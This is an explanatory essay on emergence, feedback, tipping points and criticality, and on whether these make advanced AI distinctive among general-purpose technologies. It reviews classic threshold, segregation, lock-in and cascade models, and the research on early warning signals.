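# Emergence, feedback and tipping points: do they make advanced AI historically distinctive?

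## What are emergence, feedback, tipping points and criticality?

Emergence, feedback, tipping points and criticality are concepts from the study of complex systems. The field grew out of mathematics, physics and ecology, and social scientists now apply its concepts to markets, cities and technologies. Some scholars use them to argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) differs from steam power, electricity and computing. Those three are the usual examples of general-purpose technologies, which have uses across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Other scholars reply that the older technologies had the same properties. They add that diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users through a society's organisations and habits, is slow for every technology. Much of the disagreement depends on what the terms mean.

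### Complex systems and emergence

A socio-technical system consists of people, organisations, rules and machines that depend on one another to produce a result. The electricity supply is an example. Someone who switches on a kettle relies on power stations and cables, on control-room staff who match supply to demand, on companies that trade power under a regulator's rules, and on other households not all boiling kettles at the same moment.

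Such a system is complex in the sense Herbert Simon, a social scientist, used in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). It has many parts that interact in a way that is not simple, so that "it is not a trivial matter to infer the properties of the whole", even for someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction. Simon called this a pragmatic point, not a metaphysical one. A person can believe that everything reduces to its parts in principle and still have to study the whole in practice.

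Emergence occurs when the interaction of a system's parts produces a pattern in the whole that is hard to infer from the parts alone. Philosophers distinguish weak from strong emergence. *Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers 2002) calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts, and strongly emergent if no one could deduce it, even in principle, from the facts about the parts. One of its examples of weak emergence is a shared computer that overloads at around 35 users, although that number appears nowhere in the computer's code.

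Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, set a stricter standard. He called a large-scale state weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. His example was the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. The rule contains nothing about movement, yet one pattern of five living cells, the glider, travels diagonally across the grid at one cell every four steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, spreads irregularly, producing gliders. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it grows for ever except to run the game.

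The two definitions differ on whether emergence depends on the observer. Chalmers's definition makes it depend on the observer, since what surprises one person may be obvious to another. Bedau's does not, because even someone with unlimited computing power would have to simulate the system to predict its behavior. The difference matters little for societies, because their behavior surprises observers, who can at best hope to simulate it.

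Arguments about AI and society involve only weak emergence. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence, and that a being with unlimited powers of calculation could deduce the facts of economics from all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness. Bedau found strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and could see no thriving research programme that used it. Weak emergence is still enough to make prediction difficult. A simulation of the Game of Life is exact because we know the rule and the starting position exactly, but nobody knows either exactly for an economy.

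### Feedback and the reproduction number

Feedback occurs when the effects of a change act back on whatever changed. In reinforcing feedback, also called positive feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction. For example, more electric cars on the road make it worthwhile to build more chargers, which makes other people more likely to buy electric cars. Damping feedback, or negative feedback, opposes the original change, as when a rise in the price of petrol leads people to drive less, which pushes the price back down. "Positive" and "negative" don't mean good and bad here, and a harmful process such as a bank run can be positive feedback.

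Most systems contain loops of both kinds, so it helps to have a number for the balance between them. The reproduction number, R, is how many further changes of the same kind one change causes on average. Suppose that one event triggers R others, each of those triggers R more, and so on. The total, counting the original event, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), as long as R is below 1.

At R = 0.5, one event leads to 2 in all. At R = 0.9 it leads to 10, and at R = 0.99 to 100. Raising R by a tenth, from 0.9 to 0.99, therefore multiplies the total by ten. An analyst who puts R at 0.95, give or take 0.04, cannot say whether a typical disturbance will end after 11 events or after 100.

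When R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and growth may be unlimited too. But it may also stop early, because R is an average and the first event may trigger nothing. A chain that does take off usually uses up what feeds it, such as people who have not yet heard the rumour or buyers who do not yet own the product, and R then falls below 1.

The same arithmetic works for quantities as well as countable events. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, call the number the loop gain, which is the share of a change that comes back after one trip round the loop. In their Arctic example, one degree of warming there removes about 2.5 million square kilometres of sea ice, and the darker water this exposes absorbs enough sunlight to add another 0.3 to 0.5 degrees. If every round returned the same share, the total warming would be roughly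 1.4 to 2 degrees. That is a large amplification, but it is finite and proportional to the initial warming.

R does not measure how fast a loop runs. At R = 1.1, the size of each round of change doubles after about seven rounds. That takes about seven decades if each round lasts ten years, but less than ten minutes if each lasts one minute. So a claim that a process sustains itself is not evidence of how fast it goes, or vice versa.

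### Tipping points and hysteresis

A tipping point is a threshold past which a system's own feedback carries it into a different state after a small further push. Shallow lakes are a standard example. A clear lake changes little at first as fertiliser washes in. Past some level, algae cloud the water, and the plants on the lake bed die for lack of light. Those plants had held the sediment in place and competed with the algae. Dead algae enrich the sediment, the sediment releases more phosphorus, and the mix of fish shifts towards species that eat the tiny animals that graze on algae. These changes reinforce one another until the lake settles into a murky state.

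Cutting the fertiliser back to its earlier level does not clear the water. Abrams and colleagues explain that restoration usually requires nutrient levels far below those that triggered the change, or direct action such as digging out the sediment. This is called hysteresis, which means that reversing the change that tipped a system does not restore its former state. A collapsed power grid likewise stays down until crews restore it, even if the original fault has gone. Economists see something similar in unemployment that remains high after a recession.

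Fast growth and reversible thresholds are both easy to confuse with tipping. Smartphones spread quickly, with network effects that drew in more users and habits that locked them in, but Abrams and colleagues decline to call this a tipping point because adoption had no sharp threshold. Tipping can also lead to slow change, as when an ice sheet tips and then takes millennia to collapse. A factory that adds a night shift when orders rise above a thousand a week, and drops it when they fall below a thousand, has a threshold but no hysteresis. An R above 1 is not sufficient by itself either, because an epidemic can spread through a town and die out, leaving the town's institutions much as they were.

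The threshold is seldom one fixed number. Abrams and colleagues point out that the Amazon forest might survive the loss of half its trees under some combinations of temperature, rainfall and fire, but collapse after losing a fifth under others. A system can also cross a threshold in several ways. Conditions may drift until the old state no longer exists, or a random shock may knock the system out of a state that still exists. Conditions may also change too fast for the system to keep up, even if it could have adapted to the same change made more slowly. This last route, rate-induced tipping, is especially relevant to technology, because two inventions with the same eventual effects could affect a society very differently if one arrived over a decade and the other over a century.

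### Two senses of criticality

Criticality is the state of a system at the boundary between changes that die out and changes that spread, where the reproduction number R equals 1. At this boundary, a cascade, in which one failure or decision triggers others across connected parts of a system, can be any size. Most cascades stop after a step or two, but a few spread through the whole system. Physicists reserve the word "critical" for transitions that happen at the same point in both directions, without hysteresis, but ecologists also use "critical transitions" for the kind of shift a lake undergoes.

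Some writers mean more than this by criticality. They hold that certain systems move to the boundary and stay near it on their own, a theory known as self-organised criticality. R = 1 is the critical value by definition, but the claim that a stock market keeps returning to the boundary is empirical and may be false.

### When does a change count as a tipping point?

The political scientist Manjana Milkoreit has long argued that scholars use "tipping point", and especially "social tipping point", too loosely. In *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship*, Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues (2018) gathered 9,476 publications from 1960 to 2016 on tipping points and related ideas, and read 71 papers closely. They found 23 different features in the definitions, several of them overlapping, and no agreed set for any discipline. More than a third of the 71 papers mentioned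 bifurcation theory, the mathematics behind the concept, but none of the social science papers applied it. In studies of crashes, revolutions and shifts in opinion, it was often unclear whether there were any stable states for a society to tip between. They warned that a shared term can make different underlying processes look similar.

Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, go further and prefer more specific terms. They doubt that a framework covering ocean currents, social cohesion and food waste can teach anyone much. They add that social changes that look abrupt often result from events that accumulated over decades, so crediting the last event misreads the history. The evidence for even the original social example, the "tipping" of American neighbourhoods from white to Black, is disputed.

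A study of Flint, Michigan, shows how strict the criteria for a tipping point are. *Principles for a Case Study Approach to Social Tipping Points*, by Hodbod, Milkoreit and colleagues, examines the city's food system after a change of water source in 2014 exposed residents to lead. People in Flint and in the media often describe the crisis as a tipping point. Distribution of emergency food and water rose 326% between 2016 and 2018, but it returned to its earlier level in 2019, and the rate of food security hardly changed. The researchers looked for reinforcing loops and found only chains of events that did not feed back on themselves. They concluded that the food system had not tipped, but acknowledged that they might have missed a loop. They also suggested that tipping may be rarer in societies than in lakes because people can see abrupt change coming and act to prevent it.

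None of this shows that societies cannot tip. Milkoreit herself has joined Abrams and others in defending the concept for cases that have self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence. But it does suggest that any claim that a technology has tipped a society, or will do so, should identify three things. The first is a feedback loop in which an identifiable effect acts back on its cause. The second is a threshold between conditions in which the change fades and conditions in which it sustains itself. The third is a new state that lasts after the initial push ends. A steep curve on a chart is not enough to establish any of these.

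### The argument about AI

Advanced AI means systems, built on models trained on very large amounts of data, that can do a wide range of intellectual work at or near the level of a skilled person. The term includes agents, which use software and other tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. It excludes single-purpose programs such as spam filters.

The case for treating it as a break with the past can be set out as an argument:

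1. Advanced AI, once built into economies and institutions, creates emergence, reinforcing feedback, tipping points and cascades.
2. Earlier major technologies lacked these dynamics or had them more weakly.
3. Therefore advanced AI is historically distinctive.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) supplies much of the material for premise one. Programs that predict house prices can influence the prices people pay, which then become data for later predictions. Text written by AI models ends up in the training data of later models, so errors may compound. Many products use the same few models, so a flaw in one model can appear at once in every product built on it. AI that assists with AI research would create another feedback loop.

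These mechanisms are real, and some of them clearly form closed loops, but that doesn't establish whether any has a reproduction number near 1. Kolt and colleagues report that the computing power used to train models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. That growth doesn't settle the question either, because companies could have produced it without any feedback by deciding to spend more each year.

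Premise two is a comparison, so it needs a different kind of evidence. One of Kolt and colleagues' own examples suggests that it will not be easy to defend. Power cuts can bring down internet connections, and losing those connections can cause further power cuts. This cascade contains a feedback loop, and it occurs in electrical and computing systems.

How much premise two has to establish depends on what "distinctive" means. It could mean that AI has a property no earlier major technology had, which a single good counterexample from the history of steam or electricity would refute. It could also mean that AI has a familiar property to a much greater degree. Finding the same property in an earlier technology would not refute that claim, so the two sides need measurements on a common scale, such as the strength of a feedback loop or the time it takes to complete one cycle.

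The remaining reading is that AI combines known properties in a new way. This reading is the easiest to satisfy, since every invention combines some properties as no other did, and it is interesting only if the combination has effects that the properties lack separately. It also does not need premise two as it stands. Electricity might have had strong feedback, and financial markets violent cascades, without any one technology having had both along with the other properties. A critic who found each property at full strength somewhere in the past would refute the claims of novelty and degree, but would still have to show that the properties had occurred together to refute this one.

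## Why can similar societies end up in very different states?

Two societies with much the same people, wealth and laws can end up in very different states when each person's choice depends on what others choose. Reinforcing feedback can then amplify a small difference between them or the effects of a chance event. Much of the theory goes back to three models of riots, housing and competing technologies. Two later experiments tested similar ideas on groups of people.

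### A riot that depends on one person

The sociologist Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) studies choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out. The risk of arrest falls as a riot grows, so people who would never riot alone may join a large crowd. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does. Someone willing to riot alone has a threshold of 0, and a cautious shopkeeper might have one of 80.

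In Granovetter's example, 100 people are standing in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before they join in, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. The two crowds are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51, but Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

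The example is contrived, since each rioter brings in exactly one more and a single gap in the thresholds would stop the riot from spreading. But the method works for any crowd. If r is the share of the crowd now rioting, the share rioting a moment later is F(r), the proportion of people whose thresholds are at or below r. The share stops changing when F(r) = r.

Granovetter applied this to a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. He kept the average fixed and varied the standard deviation, which measures how widely their thresholds differ. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six. Just above 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100. At the jump, the reproduction number R reaches 1, meaning each extra rioter brings in one more.

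The same crowd can also have two stable states. With a standard deviation of 10, these are about one rioter and nearly 100. Suppose people go home when the riot shrinks below their thresholds. If 14 people are rioting, the number dwindles to about one, but if 15 are, it grows until almost everyone has joined. Two identical crowds could therefore end up in opposite states if a single passer-by joined one of them.

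Luck also affects who turns up. For a city where thresholds from 0 to 99% are equally common, Granovetter calculated that 37% of random crowds of 100 would contain nobody with a threshold of zero, and so would not riot. Another 14% would contain one such person but nobody willing to be second. More than half the crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter, while others from the same city would riot on a large scale.

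### Segregation from mild preferences

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Schelling (1971) asked what happens when people of two kinds choose where to live. His simplest version, which can be done by hand, represents the people as 35 stars and 35 zeros written in a line in random order. Each person wants at least four of their eight nearest neighbours to be of their own kind. In Schelling's first line, 26 of the 70 were dissatisfied. Each of them moved in turn to the nearest place between two others that met this demand.

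When a star moves, it leaves its old star neighbours more isolated and can make the zeros near its new position discontented. Some of those waiting to move became content before their turn, while others who had been content now wanted to leave. After one round, eight were newly discontented. After a second, everyone was content, and the line consisted of six solid blocks with an average of 12 members. About 81% of neighbours were of the same kind, and 30 of the 70 had no neighbour of the other kind. But a line that alternated stars and zeros would also have satisfied everyone.

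Schelling found much the same on a board of 208 squares with 138 counters, where neighbours were the counters on the eight surrounding squares. When the counters represented people who wanted at least half their neighbours to be like themselves, the average share of like neighbours rose from about half to about four-fifths. Segregation was slight when they wanted only a third, but rose steeply as the minimum they wanted increased from about 35% to 50%. Schelling moved the counters by hand and warned that he had tried too few boards to generalise.

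Even people who would like some neighbours of the other kind end up in separate blocks, though the rules don't give anyone a preference for separation. Separation is also hard to undo. If nobody is willing to live in a very small minority, nobody will be the first to move into an area occupied by the other group, even if many would be happy there once others had followed. Schelling suggested that two groups first separated by income differences might stay separated after those differences were removed, which would be an example of hysteresis.

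The model shows that mild preferences can be enough to segregate a city, but not that they have actually done so. Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and accepted that both might matter more. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online notebook, calls the model "extremely beautiful" but says it has nothing to do with the origins of racial segregation in America.

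### Competing technologies and early luck

The economist W. Brian Arthur applied similar reasoning to technologies, first in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Many technologies become more attractive as more people adopt them, because engineers learn from experience and improve the design, or because users benefit from compatibility. A railway, for example, gains from using the same track gauge as its neighbours.

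In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the buyers prefer A and half prefer B. Each chooses the technology that is worth more to them when they arrive, given their own taste and the number of earlier adopters of each. Suppose a lead of 11 adopters outweighs anyone's taste. While the gap is smaller than that, all buyers follow their own preference, so each new buyer is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Eventually the gap reaches 11, and from then on every buyer chooses the leader and the gap keeps widening.

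With these numbers, the contest lasts for 121 buyers on average, and each technology starts with an even chance. If A gets five ahead, its chance of winning rises to 73%. More generally, if A wins by getting m ahead and B by getting n ahead, A's initial chance of winning is n/(m + n). An economist who knows everything about the buyers except their order of arrival can therefore calculate the odds but cannot predict which technology will win.

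Damping feedback gives the opposite result. If each technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it, buyers move towards whichever is behind, and the market ends up evenly split whatever order they arrive in. Reinforcing feedback does not always produce a single winner. Arthur noted that both technologies may survive if the benefits of further adoption level off, and two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market into the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different qualities of raw cotton.

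The winner need not be the better technology. One of Arthur's examples is the petrol car, which in his account gained a decisive lead over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily ahead. He cited a 1970 study for NASA which concluded that a steam engine could match the weight of a conventional car's engine and use fuel that was no more expensive. Steam might therefore have won, but a 1970 design study is weak evidence of what manufacturers could have built 70 years earlier, so this example supports lock-in less strongly than the mathematics does.

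### Why the final shares are unknowable at the start

The role of chance is easier to see in an urn that starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. Each draw makes the colour drawn more likely next time.

After two draws there are three possible mixes. The chance of drawing red twice is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, which leaves three red balls and one black, and the chance of drawing black twice is the same. The chance of red then black is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, as is the chance of black then red, so the chance of an even mix is also 1/3. *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn* (Mailler, 2023) shows that, in general, there are n + 1 possible mixes after n draws, each with a probability of 1/(n + 1). When the urn holds 100 balls, it is as likely to contain one red ball as 50 red balls.

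Yet the red share in each urn settles down. The first draw moves it from 50% to either 67% or 33%, while the draw that brings the total to 100 balls moves it by less than one percentage point. Luck matters much less in an urn that starts with 50 balls of each colour, which will end up between about 40% and 60% red 19 times out of 20.

Whether early luck has lasting effects also depends on the kind of feedback. It does when drawing a colour adds only balls of that colour. But if every draw adds balls of both colours in fixed proportions, Mailler explains, the urn approaches the same mix whether it starts with one ball of each colour or with a million red and one black.

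Mailler also describes a second procedure, which picks a percentage at random and then adds a red ball with that probability at every step. It gives exactly the same results. Someone watching a single urn therefore could not tell whether its share of red came from early luck or from a bias present from the start. Anyone explaining why one society or product succeeded has the same problem, because history happens only once.

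### Parallel audiences for the same songs

One way around this problem is to run the same history several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), using a website called the Music Lab. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to listen to, rate and download.

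The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two conditions. Those in the independent condition saw only the names of bands and songs. The others were divided among eight "worlds" and could also see how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All the worlds began with the same songs and zero downloads, so any differences between them had to come from chance and people's influence on one another.

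In the first of two experiments, the site showed the songs in a grid, in random order. In the second, it listed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much easier to see. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, with bigger hits and bigger flops. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, although part of the increase may have come from people trying whatever was at the top of the page.

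Quality still affected a song's success. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by a song's popularity in the independent group, and found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Experts may therefore fail to predict hits even if they are good judges of music, because the information they need doesn't exist when they make the prediction.

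The researchers expected social influence to be stronger in the real music market than on their site, because the real market has advertising, critics and friends who share recommendations. Their experiment is good evidence that similar populations can reach different outcomes by chance, but not that there was a tipping point, since they did not look for a threshold or test whether a hit would stay a hit after a push in the other direction.

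### How large a minority can overturn a convention

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues looked directly for a threshold. They placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired participants at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Each person typed a name for it, and both earned money if their answers matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody knew the group's size or saw what other pairs had chosen, but every group soon agreed on one name.

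Centola and colleagues then added confederates, who always used a different name. Theoretical estimates of how large such a committed minority must be to overturn a convention had ranged from 10% to 40%. The researchers ran five trials, each with one group whose minority was below 25% and one whose minority was 25% or more. In the groups below 25%, an average of 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end, compared with 72% to 100% in groups with minorities of 25% to 27%. In one trial, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

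A simple model explains why the change is so abrupt. Participants behaved roughly as if they remembered their last 12 or so partners and chose the name most likely to match the next one. The chance that a given person has heard a new name from at least seven of their last 12 partners is about 0.07% if 15% of the group is committed to it, and about 1.4% if 25% is. Each person who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else. Below the threshold, converts meet so many users of the old name that they switch back, but above it they recruit others faster than they revert. In the model, the threshold for large groups is 24.3%.

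The largest minority that failed was 21%, so the threshold for this game appears to lie between 21% and 25%. Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal figure. In their model, the threshold rises as people's memories get longer, though it stays well below half. They report no trial in which the confederates later left, so the experiment did not test whether the new name would survive without them. Based on the model, it probably would, because nobody gains by being the first to switch back.

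### From models to real societies

To explain or predict real social change with these results, researchers need to know something about people's thresholds, and they rarely do. Granovetter pointed out that thresholds are hard to measure before people act and that they change with the situation. Someone willing to join one protest may stay away from the next. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* adds that researchers cannot tell from records of real norm shifts which models can predict the next one.

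An early attempt to use real data had mixed results. In a 1977 thesis that Granovetter described, David Dozier used records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. He used 18 villages to work out how women's thresholds related to their personal characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. When the characteristics explained less than half the variation in thresholds, his predictions were worse than those of ordinary statistical methods, but when they explained more than half, the predictions were far better and many were almost exactly right. However, some of the characteristics could not have been measured until after the study period had begun, so this was not a true forecast.

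Researchers also can't identify the mechanism from outcomes alone. Seymour Spilerman studied racial disorders in American cities between 1961 and 1968 and found that the size of a city's Black population was by far the best predictor of how many it had. He thought that larger communities had more people ready to take part and more incidents that could set off a disturbance. Granovetter showed that chance could produce the same pattern. If every incident has a 10% chance of growing into a large riot, a city with one incident has a 10% chance of a large riot, while a city with ten has a 65% chance of at least one. Two cities with identical populations and grievances could easily have different histories, so a difference in their histories doesn't show that the cities themselves differed.

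Another difficulty is that people in real societies mostly meet those near them or like them, whereas the groups in Centola and colleagues' experiment were fully connected, so anyone could meet anyone. A minority that makes up 10% of a society might make up 40% of one town and change that town's conventions, or it might be spread so thinly that it changes nothing. Even one riot, in the Watts district of Los Angeles in 1965, consisted of more than 1,850 separate incidents over five days.

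Friendship can also change the outcome. Suppose someone will riot once half of a crowd of 100 has joined. With 48 rioting, that person stays out. But if 20 of the 100 are friends, 15 of whom are rioting, and each friend counts double, the perceived share rises to 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. But when Granovetter's team added friendships to the crowd in which all 100 people would otherwise riot, the most common result in most of their simulations was a single rioter. Friendships draw some people in early but hold others back, and the full riot depends on everyone joining in order.

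These models largely leave out institutions and give people little room to plan, negotiate or give orders. In reality, police may arrive and make rioting more dangerous, which raises thresholds and is a form of damping feedback. People are also attached to their customs, whereas Centola's participants had no reason to care about a name beyond the money. When the researchers added a bias towards the old convention to their model, the minority needed to overturn it was only slightly larger, but they did not test this on people.

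Institutions can also cause tipping, or reverse it. Centola and colleagues mention research on people whom the Chinese government encouraged to post anonymously on social media to steer discussion, much like confederates in the experiment. Governments can also move a whole population at once. Arthur compared lock-in to choosing which side of the road to drive on, where nobody gains by switching alone. But Sweden moved all its traffic from the left to the right on one morning in September 1967, because the government required everyone to switch together.

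## Can a sudden social or economic change be foreseen?

Foreseeing a sudden change can mean knowing whether a system can tip, when it will, or what state it will end up in, and knowing one of these does not mean knowing the others. Lenton (2011) similarly distinguished, for the climate, between knowing that an event could occur, judging that it is becoming more likely, and forecasting its date. In Arthur's market with two competing technologies, an economist can be sure that one will take over, and can estimate when, but cannot predict which. Ecologists know that a shallow lake taking in fertiliser will turn murky if it tips, but not in which year that would happen.

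### Slow recovery as a warning

Most research on timing builds on an idea that the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues set out in 2009. As a system approaches a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small shocks, because the damping feedback that restores its normal state only just outweighs the reinforcing feedback that would carry it away. Researchers call this critical slowing down. One line is enough to describe it:

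next deviation = φ × current deviation + new shock

The deviation is the system's distance from its normal state, and φ is the share of it that remains one step later. Like the reproduction number R, φ reaches 1 at the tipping point, where disturbances stop fading. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance of the deviations equals the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − φ². If the shocks always have a standard deviation of 1, the results are as follows.

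| φ | Steps for a disturbance to halve | Standard deviation of the fluctuations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 7.1 |

The shocks are no larger in the last row than in the first, but the fluctuations are six times as large and last far longer. An analyst can therefore look in ordinary records for fluctuations that are getting larger and lasting longer, without knowing their cause or where the threshold lies.

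*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* describes a test of warning signals in a whole lake. In the 2011 experiment, researchers gradually added top predators over three years to destabilise the food web, and used a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing, but it was already reorganising when they appeared. Among social changes, Fang and colleagues mention the spread of electric cars, which shows similar signals in several regions.

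Slow recovery does not indicate which state will follow, but other patterns sometimes do. Extreme deviations may become more common in one direction, or the system may flicker, switching briefly to the other state before it moves there permanently.

### False alarms and missed shifts

Researchers have often tested these signals on historical records of systems they already knew had shifted. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this to a mistake in a Californian trial. An expert calculated that a random person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description, and the court convicted a man who matched. But in a city of millions an innocent person may well match too, so the figure was not the chance that the defendant was innocent. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968.

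Boettiger and Hastings looked for the same mistake in ecology by simulating 1,000 copies of an animal population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept conditions constant, so none of the copies was drifting towards a tipping point, but 266 collapsed by chance. Just before collapsing, many of these showed a stronger rise in variance and persistence than the copies that survived. Because the population tends to return to its normal size, it collapses only after several declines in quick succession, which look like the slower recovery expected near a tipping point.

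Boettiger and Hastings argue that it is a mistake to count these as successful warnings, even though the populations did collapse, because at the moment of the warning each population was still more likely to recover than to die out. Anyone who tests warning signals only on famous stock-market crashes or revolutions could make the same mistake. Including cases where nothing happened, as a replicated experiment does automatically, avoids it.

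Other shifts come with no usable warning. A war or the failure of a large bank can push an economy out of a state that was stable until that day. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), Boettiger and Hastings accept that transitions caused purely by chance may never be detectable in advance.

The signals are also unreliable for rate-induced tipping, in which conditions change too fast for a system to keep up. Fang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple climate model. When the model's settings changed at a rate of 0.16, the temperature followed smoothly, but at 0.18 it jumped to a different state. The settings started and ended at the same values in both runs.

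Connections between systems can cause false alarms. When one system is close to tipping, its growing fluctuations can spread to another and make it look unstable, even if the second system is far from its own tipping point. For example, a sound regional economy that trades heavily with a fragile neighbour might look fragile too.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about how well early warning signals work. In *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) found that most signals performed well in most of the case studies they reviewed. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested signals on long records of plant and animal plankton from nine lakes and found that most did no better than chance. They classified only four of the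 18 series as true critical transitions. How the systems were chosen may explain part of the disagreement, since researchers are more likely to write case studies about systems that tipped, whereas five of the nine lakes had no previously reported shift.

Sudden changes in societies are hard to foresee for further reasons. Economic records are short, and with 50 annual observations an analyst who estimates φ at 0.9 cannot rule out either 0.8 or 1. Traders who believe a warning of a crash will sell at once, which may bring the crash forward or erase the pattern that gave the warning. And most systems are not about to tip, so even a good signal will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 local housing markets will crash next year, and that a signal detects eight of them but also goes off in a tenth of the other 990. It will give 107 alarms, 99 of them false.

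### Sandpiles and heavy tails

If self-organised criticality describes societies, their largest upheavals may be harder still to forecast. The physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced the theory in 1987 with a sandpile model. Grains fall one at a time on random squares of a grid. A square that collects four grains topples and passes one to each of its four neighbours, which may topple in turn. Grains that fall off the edge are lost.

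On an almost empty grid, a falling grain rarely topples anything, so R is near 0 and sand accumulates. As more squares hold three grains, R rises and avalanches get longer, until they carry sand over the edge as fast as it arrives. Large avalanches thin the pile when it gets too full, and new grains refill it when it gets too sparse. This damping feedback keeps R close to 1 without anyone adjusting it.

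In a simplified model of cascades, each event independently triggers a random number of others, averaging R. At R = 0.9, about 1.7% of cascades reach 100 events and practically none reach 10,000. At R = 1, about 8% reach 100 and 0.8% reach 10,000, so a cascade a hundred times as large is only a tenth as likely. When the same ratio holds at every scale, the distribution is called a power law. It has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme events are much more common than a bell curve would imply.

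In the sandpile, the grain that sets off the largest avalanche is no different from one that does nothing. The size of the avalanche depends on how the whole pile is arranged, so a historian who looks for an unusually large cause behind a large event may not find one. When sizes vary this widely, averages are also poor guides to individual cases. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) notes that the average American city, town or village had 8,226 inhabitants in 2000, while New York had about 8 million.

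Heavy tails do not prove that a system organises itself in this way, because they also arise when cities or firms grow by random percentages, or when things attract more attention because they are already popular. Researchers have often identified power laws from a roughly straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, but other distributions can look just as straight.

Clauset and colleagues applied stricter tests to 24 data sets that people had suspected of following power laws. Seventeen were consistent with one, but only word frequencies were convincing, because in the other cases at least one alternative remained plausible or fitted better. Earthquakes and forest fires, two of the usual examples of self-organised criticality, failed the test. But a power law that tails off at the largest sizes fitted both better than a pure one, and any finite sandpile would produce such a tailing-off,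 so the result does not refute the theory for them.

Data on 211 American power cuts between 1984 and 2002 were consistent with both a power law and a log-normal distribution, which typically results from random percentage growth. Clauset and colleagues warn that two curves can fit the same data equally well but give enormously different odds of an event larger than any on record. To show that a power grid or a market organises itself to the critical point, researchers would need to find the mechanism that keeps R near 1, as the loss of sand does in the pile.

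### How much of a cascade anyone could predict

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to measure the limits of prediction in a setting with unusually plentiful data. They collected 852 million Twitter posts from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites. They predicted how often other users would repost each one, using information available before it was posted.

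Their best model explained 42% of the variance in the number of reposts, or 48% for the posts with complete information. (A perfect forecast would explain 100%, and guessing the average every time would explain none.) The past success of the post's author alone explained almost as much as all the information combined. Its content explained less than 5%.

The unexplained half could be due to weak models or to chance. To measure the effect of chance alone, Martin and colleagues simulated 8 billion cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users, where they knew everything except the outcomes of chance events. This knowledge explained 93% of the variance when all items were equally infectious, but only 60% when the items' reproduction numbers (R) varied by just 15% around an average of 0.2, probably because more infectious items produce larger and more erratic cascades. Imperfect knowledge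 lowered the explained share further. With equally infectious items, raising the error in estimating R from 20% to 30% reduced it from 80% to below 60%.

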